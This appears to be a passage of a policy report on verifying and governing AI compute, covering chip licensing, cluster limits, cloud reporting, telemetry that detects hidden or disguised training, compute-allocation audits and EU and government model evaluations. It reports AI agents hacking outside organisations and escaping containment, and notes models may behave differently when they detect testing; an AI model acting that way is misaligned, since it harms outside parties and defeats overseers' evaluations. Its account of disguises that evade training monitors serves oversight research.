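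### Chips that need a licence to run

A location check does not stop a missing chip from working. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp and colleagues, 2024), published by the research organisation RAND, describes chips that would stop working without a current licence. In one version, the licence is a digitally signed message that allows one chip to perform a set number of operations. The chip checks the signature, counts down as it works, and stops when the allowance runs out. The owner then has to apply for another licence, which the licensing authority can refuse if the chip is missing from its registered site.

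Licences would make errors in the register less serious. A chip running at 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s would use up an allowance of 10^21 operations in about 29 days. If 2,900 chips disappeared just after renewal, they could together perform at most 2.9 × 10^24 operations before stopping, less than a third of the EU's threshold.

The difficulty is building a counter that owners cannot tamper with. Ansari compares three designs. The first scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each able to switch off part of it. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. The blocks back one another up, but all of them are physically exposed. The second puts a single "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure between the chip and the outside world. This is easier to protect, but the design depends on one part, and nobody has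 published how much it would slow the chip down. The third and cheapest uses the performance counters that H100s already contain. Ansari considers these the weakest against a determined opponent because they were designed for debugging and firmware can access them. He suggests using them where owners cooperate and developing the sealed processor for cases that need more assurance.

Ansari says such metering still needs research and development. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. Even if the firms started now, licences would not cover most chips until sometime between 2032 and 2034.

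Another proposal, "fixed set", would allow fast connections only within an approved group of chips. Rahman writes that this would block the communication that DiLoCo depends on. That seems doubtful, because DiLoCo was designed to work over slow connections. To block it, the rule would have to restrict slow traffic as well.

### Limits on unregistered clusters

Under a cluster threshold, only owners with more than a certain amount of linked hardware must register, so there is no need to track every small purchase. The revoked US order set its threshold at about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues propose 16, as part of an agreement that would ban pre-training above 10^24 FLOP and monitor training from 10^22 FLOP upwards. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a single site below the threshold poses little threat to the ban. However, Rahman found that many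 such sites could work together.

Rahman also proposes a memory limit, because the size of the model a site can hold depends on memory as well as speed. Training needs space for the parameters, their gradients and the running averages used to update them. The limit would be 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind built into AI chips, which is the total in 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Owners would have to register any cluster that exceeded the speed limit or the memory limit.

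Rahman estimates that the memory limit would reduce the largest model an unregistered site could train from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. A network of unregistered sites would need about five times as many sites to produce an equally good model, and a 10^25 FLOP run would cost about 50% more. These estimates are rough because they come from a simulator based on experiments with no more than 16 copies of a model. The limit would make such a run harder but not impossible, and much of its value is that a larger operation is easier for other methods to detect.

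Rahman expects the burden on everyone else to be low, because research workstations and typical eight-chip servers, with 640 gigabytes, fall below the limit. That is true of servers with H100s but not of those with newer chips. Eight B200s have more than 1,400 gigabytes and are about as fast as 18 H100s, so one server would exceed both limits. Every participant in Covenant-72B would have had to register. This would help find such runs, but any university department that bought a single new server would also have to register. One passage in the paper puts the memory limit at 4,000 gigabytes, which such a server would not reach, though it would still exceed the speed limit.

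### Informants, money and inspections

A company can train a model in one secure building with a small technical team. A run across hundreds of sites needs many more people to buy, install and repair the machines, and any of them might report it. If each of n people independently has a probability p of doing so, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person involved has an independent 1% chance of informing, the chance that at least one does is 18% with 20 people and 95% with 300. In practice, their decisions are not independent, because colleagues share loyalties and fears, and someone who installs a server may not know what it is for. Still, the number of potential informants grows with the number of sites.

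Rewards for informants can raise p. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial wrongdoing 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would do the same for export control violations. Under the text in the Congressional Record (2026), a report that led to a $10 million fine could earn the informant between $1 million and $3 million once the government had collected the fine. Foreigners could claim rewards, and anyone could report anonymously, although the government could ask for a name before paying. The Commerce Department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible. An employer that dismissed someone for reporting could have to reinstate them with double back pay. Compliance staff and auditors could generally claim rewards only in special cases, for instance if they had told the company about the violation at least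 120 days earlier.

The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026, but it is not yet law. The House received it the next day and held it at the desk, the latest action CongressDocket lists. If enacted, the bill would cover illegal exports but not undeclared training on legally owned chips. Rahman recommends a parallel programme for unauthorised training runs, which would first need a law making such runs illegal or reportable.

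Investigators can also trace payments for chips. At $25,000 each, 2,900 H100s cost more than $70 million before servers, buildings and electricity. Private buyers who spend that much leave records with banks, suppliers and customs offices, which investigators can compare with the register. If a company has paid for 3,000 chips but registered only 500, investigators can ask about the other 2,500.

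Once investigators suspect a site, a short-notice inspection, also called a challenge inspection, can show what is there before anyone has time to move it. Rahman cites as a precedent the nuclear inspections that the United States and Russia carried out on each other's territory after 2011, up to 18 a year. Short notice matters even more for computers, which are easier to move than missile silos. Evidence from one site may lead investigators to the others, but methods like Decoupled DiLoCo can keep training after losing a site, so Rahman advises inspecting suspected sites at the same time.

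### How the measures compare

Rahman rates how well six measures would work against distributed training that breaks the rules, assuming governments had put the measures in place. The ratings are one researcher's judgements, not measurements.

| Measure | Against companies and other non-state groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location verification | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
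| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit of 1,280 GB | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

Internet traffic monitoring, which Kryś and colleagues suggested, gets the lowest rating because encryption hides the contents of most traffic and low-communication training produces too little traffic to stand out.

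No measure rates "high" against a state. A government that wanted to hide a run could keep its own chips off the register, refuse inspectors and punish informants. Rahman also rates the register and location verification as one measure, so the table does not show how well a register would work alone. For most chips now in use, the register would have to work alone, so "high" is probably too generous a rating for the next few years.

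Ansari instead rates how ready the technology is. His taxonomy places 20 hardware-level mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement on a scale from "currently deployable" through "near-term" and "requires R&D" to "speculative". Among the monitoring mechanisms, cloud companies' billing records and rough checks of power use are deployable now, know-your-customer rules are near-term, and on-chip metering requires R&D. He finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, including on-chip metering and hardware-embedded enforcement, are the least mature. He also thinks the opportunity to introduce them is limited, because chip manufacturing may become less concentrated while engineers are still developing them. In his view, it would be enough for tampering to leave evidence, as with international nuclear inspections, even if the chips could still be altered.

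Rahman's recommendations and Ansari's ratings both favour starting with records and people while engineers develop better chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) combines these approaches in six layers. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers and intelligence services. The layers are meant to be largely independent, so that a failure in one does not disable the rest. If six independent layers each had a 30% chance of exposing a violation, there would be about an 88% chance that at least one did. The real figure could be much lower against a state, since a government that expels inspectors can also silence its engineers.

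### The Chip Security Act

American export law already creates some of the records that a register would need. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect in November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The licence covers only the shipment of a chip and is not needed for the chip to run.

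The Chip Security Act would require checks on chips after export. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026), the vote came a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Negotiators then added the act to the annual defence bill, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. As of 9 December, both chambers still had to vote on the bill, so the act was close to passing but not law.

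The version of the Chip Security Act that the House committee approved would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export. An earlier draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists the main options as periodic on-site audits, certification by a US-headquartered company that it still controls the chips, and location checks using landmark servers. If the department chose audits, companies could comply without new technology. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could prepare for them. Rehman has no legal training, but this objection is sound. The act would also not track chips that never leave the United States, so it could not reveal an undeclared training run there.

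### Cost, security, privacy and consumer hardware

The chip industry objects to the cost and doubts that the technology will work. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) calls the proposed mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warns that they could undermine trust in American chips. Nvidia belongs to the association but may disagree about feasibility. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview with Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him they could build the mechanisms, though they never put it in writing. The worry about trust is harder to dismiss, because if foreign buyers switched to chips from other countries to avoid tracking, an American system would cover a smaller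 share of the world's chips.

Others fear that attackers would exploit the mechanisms. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares them to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device that gave the US government a way to read users' messages. An AT&T researcher found a major flaw in it in 1994, and it was never widely used. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that a location check does not let anyone read what a chip is processing. That is a fair answer for location checks, but licences that can switch a chip off are more dangerous. An attacker could keep smuggled chips running by stealing the authority's signing key, or shut down a data centre by blocking renewals.

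On privacy, the Action Fund says companies would hold the location data and contact the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would go further by letting the Commerce Department require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm what it is meant to confirm. For chips in data centres, most of this information is commercially sensitive rather than personal.

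Privacy matters much more for consumer hardware, because manufacturers sell tens of millions of graphics cards a year, mostly to people who play games. A fast graphics card does about a tenth of the useful work of an H100, so around 29,000 of them could reach 10^25 FLOP in 100 days if memory and slow connections were no obstacle. Leaving these cards out of a register means missing a run like Agora, which used about a three-hundredth of the EU's threshold. That seems an acceptable loss while runs on consumer machines remain so far below the threshold, particularly since it would be hard to recruit 29,000 cards without attracting attention.

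## Cloud reporting and checks on how chips are used

A chip register can show that a data centre holds 10,000 chips, but not whether they are training a model or answering customers' questions. A cloud company that rents out the chips sees who pays for them and how long they run, and it can measure some of what they do. Governments could require cloud companies to report this. But many large AI developers own their chips, so under newer proposals outside auditors would check the developers' records.

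### What a cloud company would report

Know-your-customer rules require a business to identify its customers and report certain activity. Banks have followed such rules for decades, and *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes extending them to companies that rent out AI chips. These companies would gather information on customers above a compute threshold, look for fraud and keep records. They would also tell the government about any customer that matched its definition of a "high-risk" profile. The government would review the threshold regularly, because developers need less compute each year for the same result.

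Cloud companies already hold much of this information. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, point out that they need identity and usage records to send bills and run their equipment. An invoice alone puts a ceiling on a customer's training compute. If a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 60 days, the most they could perform at peak speed is

10,000 × 60 × 86,400 seconds × 10^15 FLOP/s ≈ 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP

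At the 40% of peak speed that large runs typically reach, the total is about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. The customer could have used these chips to pass the EU's threshold but not California's. The invoice does not show whether the customer trained anything. Finding out what data a model was trained on, or whether the developer tested it for dangerous abilities, would currently require access to the customer's code and data.

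Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to companies that supply their own computing, such as Meta. Otherwise a developer could avoid the rules by owning its data centres. But self-reporting is a much weaker check than a supplier's reports on its customers.

### The American proposals

Executive Order 14110 required the US Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report any that trained a highly capable model. The department's draft rule, published in January 2024, would have required cloud companies to verify each foreign customer's name, address, source of payment and ultimate owners. They would also have had to report within 15 days if a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The draft did not cover American customers, although Heim and colleagues recommended adding those who used compute at the level of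 the most advanced models.

A second draft rule, in September 2024, would have required developers themselves to report to the department every quarter. They would have reported any training run above 10^26 operations, or any cluster above the order's threshold, that they had under way or planned for the next six months, and then answered questions about security and safety testing. The rule would have given the government notice before a large run began, which California's current law does not provide.

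The department had not finalised either rule when, in January 2025, President Trump revoked the order behind both the quarterly reports and the reports on foreign training runs. The identity checks were also based on an earlier order, from January 2021, which the revocation did not affect, so the department could return to them without a new law.

Export controls were written for physical goods, so a foreign company that could not buy an advanced chip could often rent remote access to one in another country. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department require licences for such rentals. The House of Representatives passed one version in 2024, which lapsed without a Senate vote, and another in January 2026, but a House vote alone does not change the law. The interim rule on remote access that took effect in November 2026 works through licences for shipping chips to certain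 countries, so it does not create a general duty to identify cloud customers. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, was still urging Congress and the Commerce Department to close gaps in the chip controls.

A government may, however, have more influence over a rented chip than over an exported one if it knows who the customers are. Heim and Egan note in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that a government can control where a chip first goes but has no direct control over later resale. A cloud company keeps the chip and can refuse access to customers in particular countries.

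### Adding up the parts of a run

Reports from separate cloud companies are of limited use against compute structuring unless somebody combines them. For example, if each company must report only customers that use more than 10^26 FLOP in a year, a developer could split a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP across three companies without any of them having to report it.

| Record | Customer on the contract | Compute in the year (FLOP) | Above 10^26? |
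|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company A | Birch Research | 4 × 10^25 | No |
| Cloud company B | Birch Labs | 4 × 10^25 | No |
| Cloud company C | BR Holdings | 4 × 10^25 | No |
| Shared record | One owner behind all three | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |

All three companies have followed the rule, and none has anything to report. A shared record reveals the run only if the cloud companies report usage below the threshold. If they reported every customer above 10^25 FLOP, for example, all three parts would appear in the record.

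Whoever keeps the record would also need to collect ownership details and company registration numbers, as well as names, to know that the three customers have the same owner. The cloud companies would have to count compute in the same way and over the same period. Even then, a match would only be a reason to ask questions, because many businesses use several cloud companies for ordinary reasons. A firm that runs a popular chatbot on three of them could produce the same total without training a model.

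Transformer suggests that the government run the sharing programme. Competition law restricts rivals from telling one another who their customers are and how much they buy, but if each cloud company reported separately to a government office, that office could match the reports without any company seeing its rivals' figures. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that American and British authorities were already examining competition in this market, but expect reporting rules to have little effect on competition because the rules would cover only the largest suppliers and customers.

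*Compute Monitoring*, an article in a Harvard law journal, argues that the US Constitution may only weakly protect the privacy of usage figures, because customers have already given them to a business. Encrypted content keeps stronger protection. Whether a customer has agreed to monitoring depends on how clear and specific the terms of service are. The article also concludes that the government can probably require routine compute data, but that a demand for subjective or burdensome reports could be challenged on free speech grounds. A scheme that collected names, owners and chip-hours would therefore be much safer legally than one that asked cloud companies to read their customers' code or judge how dangerous a model was.

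Seferis and Fist argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud companies can probably detect split runs from information they can realistically obtain. This depends on each company being able to tell that its part of the work is training.

### Telling training from other work

Workload classification means inferring from technical signals whether chips are training a model, running one or doing something else. Nvidia's chips already have built-in counters for power draw, temperature, processor and memory activity, clock speeds and data traffic. A cloud company can read these counters without slowing the customer's work or seeing the customer's data.

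In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine such signals once a second during 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip. They used the recordings to build a program that distinguishes training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work.

Those error rates are low, but most recordings in a real cloud might not come from training. Suppose that a company checks 10,000 recordings and 100 of them come from training runs. The program would correctly flag about 99 and wrongly flag

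9,900 × 0.0306 ≈ 303

so three-quarters of the alarms would be false. A company could reduce the problem by checking only customers with thousands of chips, by setting the program to flag only clearer cases, or by waiting for repeated alarms. Waiting costs little when a training run lasts for weeks.

A customer who wanted to avoid detection might disguise training as other work. Rahman and Tajdari tested the program on each of 20 families of disguise after it had learned only from the other 19. It recognised the unfamiliar disguises 92.2% of the time on average. The rate was lowest, at 43% to 87%, when the disguise's designer had studied an earlier version of the program. Detection was at least 99.6% for training spread over several chips. This is encouraging because every large run uses thousands of chips, but the biggest machines tested had only eight.

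Training is hard to disguise partly because it uses about three times as much computing as inference on the same number of tokens, by the arithmetic behind 6ND. But the monitor has no token count, so it has to detect the extra work from patterns in the signals.

The method suits cloud companies, whose customers cannot normally alter the counters. It is much less reliable when an inspector checks a company that owns its chips, because the company controls the software that reports the readings and could send false ones. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested a way around this problem. They clamped a current sensor around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded it in five-second stretches. The recordings let them distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models new to their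 program. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power draw when the chip updated the model's parameters, a step that depends on memory speed.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four disguises, testing a detection program on each one after training it on the other three. The program caught the first three disguises at least 99% of the time, but the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. A rule that looked specifically for the dip in power raised that score to at least 98%. But they added the rule after seeing the disguise, so the improved score is a poor guide to how the monitor would handle a new one. The disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%, so even an imperfect monitor can make hidden training much more expensive.

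An alternative is to build the monitor from recordings of permitted work and have it flag everything else. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) did this with recordings of idle chips and inference. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of training it was given, disguised or not. In a separate test, it caught all 188 episodes of training mixed in with permitted inference, typically within three seconds. But the inspector has to supervise the original recordings, because if they contain hidden training, the monitor can treat later training as normal.

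Kimpson's monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but at that rate, monitors on every chip in a 10,000-chip data centre would raise more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. An inspector would have to look for alarms from many chips at once.

Measuring a whole site's power avoids the need for a sensor on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) examines how monitoring a data centre's power for longer raises the chance of detecting training. For one kind of disguised training, the method flagged 68% of runs within an hour and all of them within six hours. For a kind that is harder to detect, it flagged 87% within a day. The false alarm rate over a day was about 0.15%, but it would rise in practice if other customers' work resembled training, which the study treats as a separate problem.

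These tests make a good case for further trials, but none shows that the methods work in a commercial data centre with tens of thousands of chips. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, says in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that the tools for verifying a treaty are not ready to deploy. The Institute for Progress proposes that the US government and industry build test sites and, eventually, a fully verifiable data centre.

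### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

Even a perfect classifier would have trouble with reinforcement learning, because most of the chips involved are generating attempts at problems, which really is inference. With the same four-to-one split between generating and training as in INTELLECT-2, a reinforcement learning stage of 10^25 FLOP would look like this:

Generating attempts: 0.8 × 10^25 = 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which looks like inference

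Adjusting parameters: 0.2 × 10^25 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which looks like training

A cloud company that added up only the second figure would miss four-fifths of the stage. If a different cloud company hosted the generating machines, that company might correctly classify everything it hosted as inference and have nothing to report. A chip does much the same physical work whether it is writing answers for a customer or for a training program, so a power reading does not show where the answers go next.

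The published accuracy figures do not show how large this problem is. Rahman and Tajdari list supervised training, several ways of spreading training across chips, fine-tuning and disguised runs among their 867 training runs, but no reinforcement learning. Researchers could partly address this omission by testing classifiers on whole reinforcement learning systems, including the regular delivery of new parameters to the generating machines. A cloud company that hosted both groups of machines might notice this traffic. Otherwise, the developer's own records are the best evidence.

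### Accounting for all of a company's compute

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and policy proposals on AI, proposed that the leading developers account for all use of their chips. Lifland (2026) makes the case in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. Companies would regularly report what share of their compute goes to each purpose, and outside auditors would check the reports, though no law requires this.

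Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how it would work:

1. The company logs every use of its chips, in chip-hours. Each entry records the type of chip, the time and who started the work. Entries for inference also record the model, the number of tokens and whether the output goes into training.
2. The company converts the different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sorts the work by purpose. The main division is between research that makes AI more capable and everything else, including serving customers, safety research and checks for misuse. It also estimates how much of its hardware is idle.
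3. The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error. It also describes a random sample of the projects it has classified as not improving capabilities. Dean and Larsen suggest about 30, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.
4. An outside auditor verifies the figures.

In Dean and Larsen's illustration, a company uses 66% of its compute for capabilities research when nothing restrains it, and 20% after agreeing to slow down. Most of the freed compute would go to serving customers.

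Such a log would cover research that compute thresholds don't capture. If a company ran 2,000 experiments of 5 × 10^22 FLOP each, the experiments would use 10^26 FLOP in total, but each would be 200 times smaller than the EU's threshold. The log would also help monitor reinforcement learning. Dean and Larsen count the attempts a model generates during this training as internal inference, which they then sort by whether it serves capabilities research. They put answers written for customers in a separate category if the company later trains on them.

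Lifland argues that small experiments matter even to a government that wants to delay only large training runs. If researchers keep improving their methods during the delay, the next large run will benefit from all the improvements at once, and capabilities could jump. Rivals could also steal the improvements in the meantime. The earlier evidence on algorithmic efficiency supports the concern. However, some gains appear only in large runs, and a company might find them harder to discover without such runs.

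The auditor has to establish that the company used the chips the auditor can see as it claims, and that it has no others. A chip register would help with the second task. Dean and Larsen consider the basic log and audit too weak for a company under strong pressure to cheat, but argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even then. This figure is an estimate for a scheme that does not yet exist, and it assumes that companies would accept the extra measures. It also assumes that auditors could deal with the two problems Dean and Larsen worry about most, which are computing bought from outside the company and capabilities research labelled as something else.

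An error of 6% would still leave room for a large training run. If a company had 300,000 H100-equivalents, 6% would be 18,000. Over 100 days, at 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP per chip, they could perform

18,000 × (3.5 × 10^21) ≈ 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP

or six times the EU's threshold. The disclosures would be good at showing whether a company had cut its research from 66% of its compute to 20%. They would be much worse at proving that it had not trained one particular model.

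The classification also involves judgement. Dean and Larsen admit that they cannot define capabilities research precisely, and work on making a model more reliable could reasonably count as either safety or capabilities. Publishing sample projects would let outsiders challenge some of these choices. For enforcement, they suggest that companies first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 already requires, and later make them in financial reports or under a new regulation with serious penalties. This order seems sensible because companies could start without waiting for a new law, but early disclosures would depend heavily on the companies' honesty.

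### Checking that chips only run approved models

Inference-only verification is a narrower check of whether the monitored chips are doing anything except running permitted models. It is meant for an agreement that pauses training altogether. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification to pace frontier AI* (Lui, 2026) describes sampled recomputation as one possible check. An inspector picks some of the recorded answers at random, runs the approved model again on the same inputs and compares the results. Another option is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the company prove mathematically that it did the calculation correctly without revealing the data.

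The inspector also has to account for computing capacity that produced no recorded answers. Suppose an approved model takes 10^11 FLOP per token and a chip can do 10^14 useful operations per second. The chip could generate 1,000 tokens per second, or about 86 million a day. If the records contain only 50 million, about 42% of the day's capacity is unexplained. The chip may have been idle, working inefficiently, or doing something undeclared.

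Checking that chips run only approved models is simpler than auditing everything a company uses its chips for, because the inspector needs only a list of those models and does not have to judge what counts as capabilities research. A commenter on the LessWrong post *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* therefore recommends starting with inference and the testing of finished models, and adding training once inspectors can verify it.

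Lui does not reject such work but warns against devoting most technical and political effort to it. Verifying training is probably harder, but it would allow an agreement that permits some runs, such as those below a certain number of FLOP. Governments that refused a complete pause might accept a limit. If only inference checks were ready, negotiators would have no reliable way to offer such a limit.

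Recomputation can also miss work done for reinforcement learning or distillation, because it does not show what a model's outputs will be used for. An approved model can generate millions of attempts or answers on a fully inspected site, and every one will pass the check. Somebody can then use them to train a different model on chips that the inspector does not monitor. A log of where outputs go, as in the AI Futures Project's proposal, would cover part of this gap if the same company did the training.

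### People who use their own hardware

All these methods need a cloud company, a known site or a developer that keeps records. A volunteer who trains part of a model on a graphics card at home has no cloud contract and no auditor. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier also worked on consumer cards, but somebody would have to install monitoring on private computers. They note that proposals for AI governance generally exclude consumer hardware. Most of the machines in the Agora run would therefore have fallen outside every scheme described here.

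Cloud reporting could cover volunteers who rent their chips, but each would be a very small customer. Each participant in Covenant-72B needed eight B200s, which are about as fast as 18 H100s. In 100 days they would perform around 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold. A shared record would not combine the participants' computing, because it matches customers by owner and these customers had different owners.

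## Rules triggered by capability, deployment or company size

Hundreds of volunteers can train a model together without any of them renting enough compute to attract attention. But anyone with access to the finished model can test what it does, and most people will encounter it only when somebody offers it to the public. A government can therefore impose duties based on a model's abilities, its release or the company behind it, even without knowing how much compute the training took. The EU, China and California each have a law that does at least one of these, although California's still depends partly on compute.

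### How the EU can designate a smaller model

A capability trigger is a rule that applies once tests show that a model can do a specified thing, however it was trained. The EU comes closest to having such a law, because exceeding the compute threshold in its AI Act only creates a presumption that a model has "high impact capabilities", and the European Commission can also decide under *Article 51* that a general-purpose model below the threshold has equivalent capabilities or impact. A model has high impact capabilities if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models.

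In making this decision, the Commission must consider seven criteria, which appear in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, a law firm's copy of the text:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or estimates of the training run's cost, length or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and other tests, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use
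- its reach in the EU market, which the act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users there have access
- the number of registered end users

The annex sets no weights or minimum scores. The Commission could therefore designate a model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP if it performs as well as the leading models and thousands of European companies rely on it. Designating models on these grounds would cover gains from better algorithms, distillation or extra inference compute, which a compute threshold can miss.

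The power covers only general-purpose models, however, so it would usually exclude a model that produces only DNA sequences, even though the annex mentions biological sequences. The comparison with "the most advanced" models also becomes harder to meet as the frontier advances. If a volunteer network built a dangerous model that was two years behind the leaders, its provider could argue that the model's capabilities were no longer "high impact". The Commission could answer with *Recital 111*, which explains the law's purpose and compares the model with those "captured by the set threshold", many of which are no longer at the frontier.

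The European Commission can open a case on its own initiative or after a warning from the AI Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel sends the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission then assesses the matter and decides how to respond. The provider of a designated model must test it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

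There is no public sign that the European Commission has ever designated a model below the threshold. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November 2026, mentions neither a designation nor an alert in its account of the panel's work. This does not prove that there have been none, but the Commission appointed the panel only in June, so the alert procedure has had little time to produce a case.

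The panel has instead helped with an inquiry into large, well-known developers. It contributed questions to the requests for information that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had hacked outside organisations. The AI Office asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, including whether it affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the investigation raises the question of whether the act covers models that escape while a company is still testing them.

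### Government tests of open models

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) regularly test what leading models can do. Their tests include open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Neither country has a general law that imposes duties on a developer when a model reaches a certain score, so the tests provide evidence but do not themselves trigger legal duties.

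UK AISI tests hacking ability in two ways. It measures particular skills with short tasks at four levels of difficulty. It also uses "cyber ranges", simulated networks with security flaws in which a model must plan and carry out a long attack by itself. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test of Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched on 16 July and planned to release for download by 27 July.

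One exercise was a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, an attacker who could try 22 times would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 0.90

The average therefore understates what a patient attacker could do with the model. But ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate well, since one success in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Real networks may also have staff who notice failed attacks.

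CAISI also compares models' general abilities. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that the centre tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, in April 2026. In a later assessment, CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. These comparisons suggest that after a worrying ability first appears in a leading American model, a government has well under a year to prepare before it reaches a model anyone can download.

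The Kimi K3 test shows the main weakness of relying on finished models. The institutes tested the model after training but before the planned release of its parameters, which is about as early as an outsider can expect. Even if the results had been alarming, neither institute could have ordered Moonshot to cancel the release. A recall can stop companies from supplying a model but cannot remove the copies people have already downloaded.

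Tests can underestimate a model's capabilities. Users may later give the model better tools, let it reason for longer or retrain it, so a low score does not show that it will remain harmless. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

Closed models are harder to study because testers need the developer's cooperation. The AI Office is seeking advice on "embedded evaluations" of systemic-risk models, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. The term usually means testers work inside the company, with access that ordinary customers lack. Such access could help them test earlier and more thoroughly, but only at companies the regulator already knows about.

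### Limits based on how well a model predicts text

Another way to measure a model is by how well it predicts text, and a limit based on this would not depend on how much compute the developer used. In Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist proposes perplexity as a shared measure for all developers. Perplexity is low when a model gives high probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. Its logarithm is the average error that pre-training tries to reduce:

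log-perplexity = −(ln p_1 + … + ln p_n) ÷ n

Here n is the number of tokens in the test text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, its log-perplexity is about 0.77. Its perplexity is e^0.77, or about 2.2, so on average it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

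*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's test data and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between about 0.70 and 0.68.

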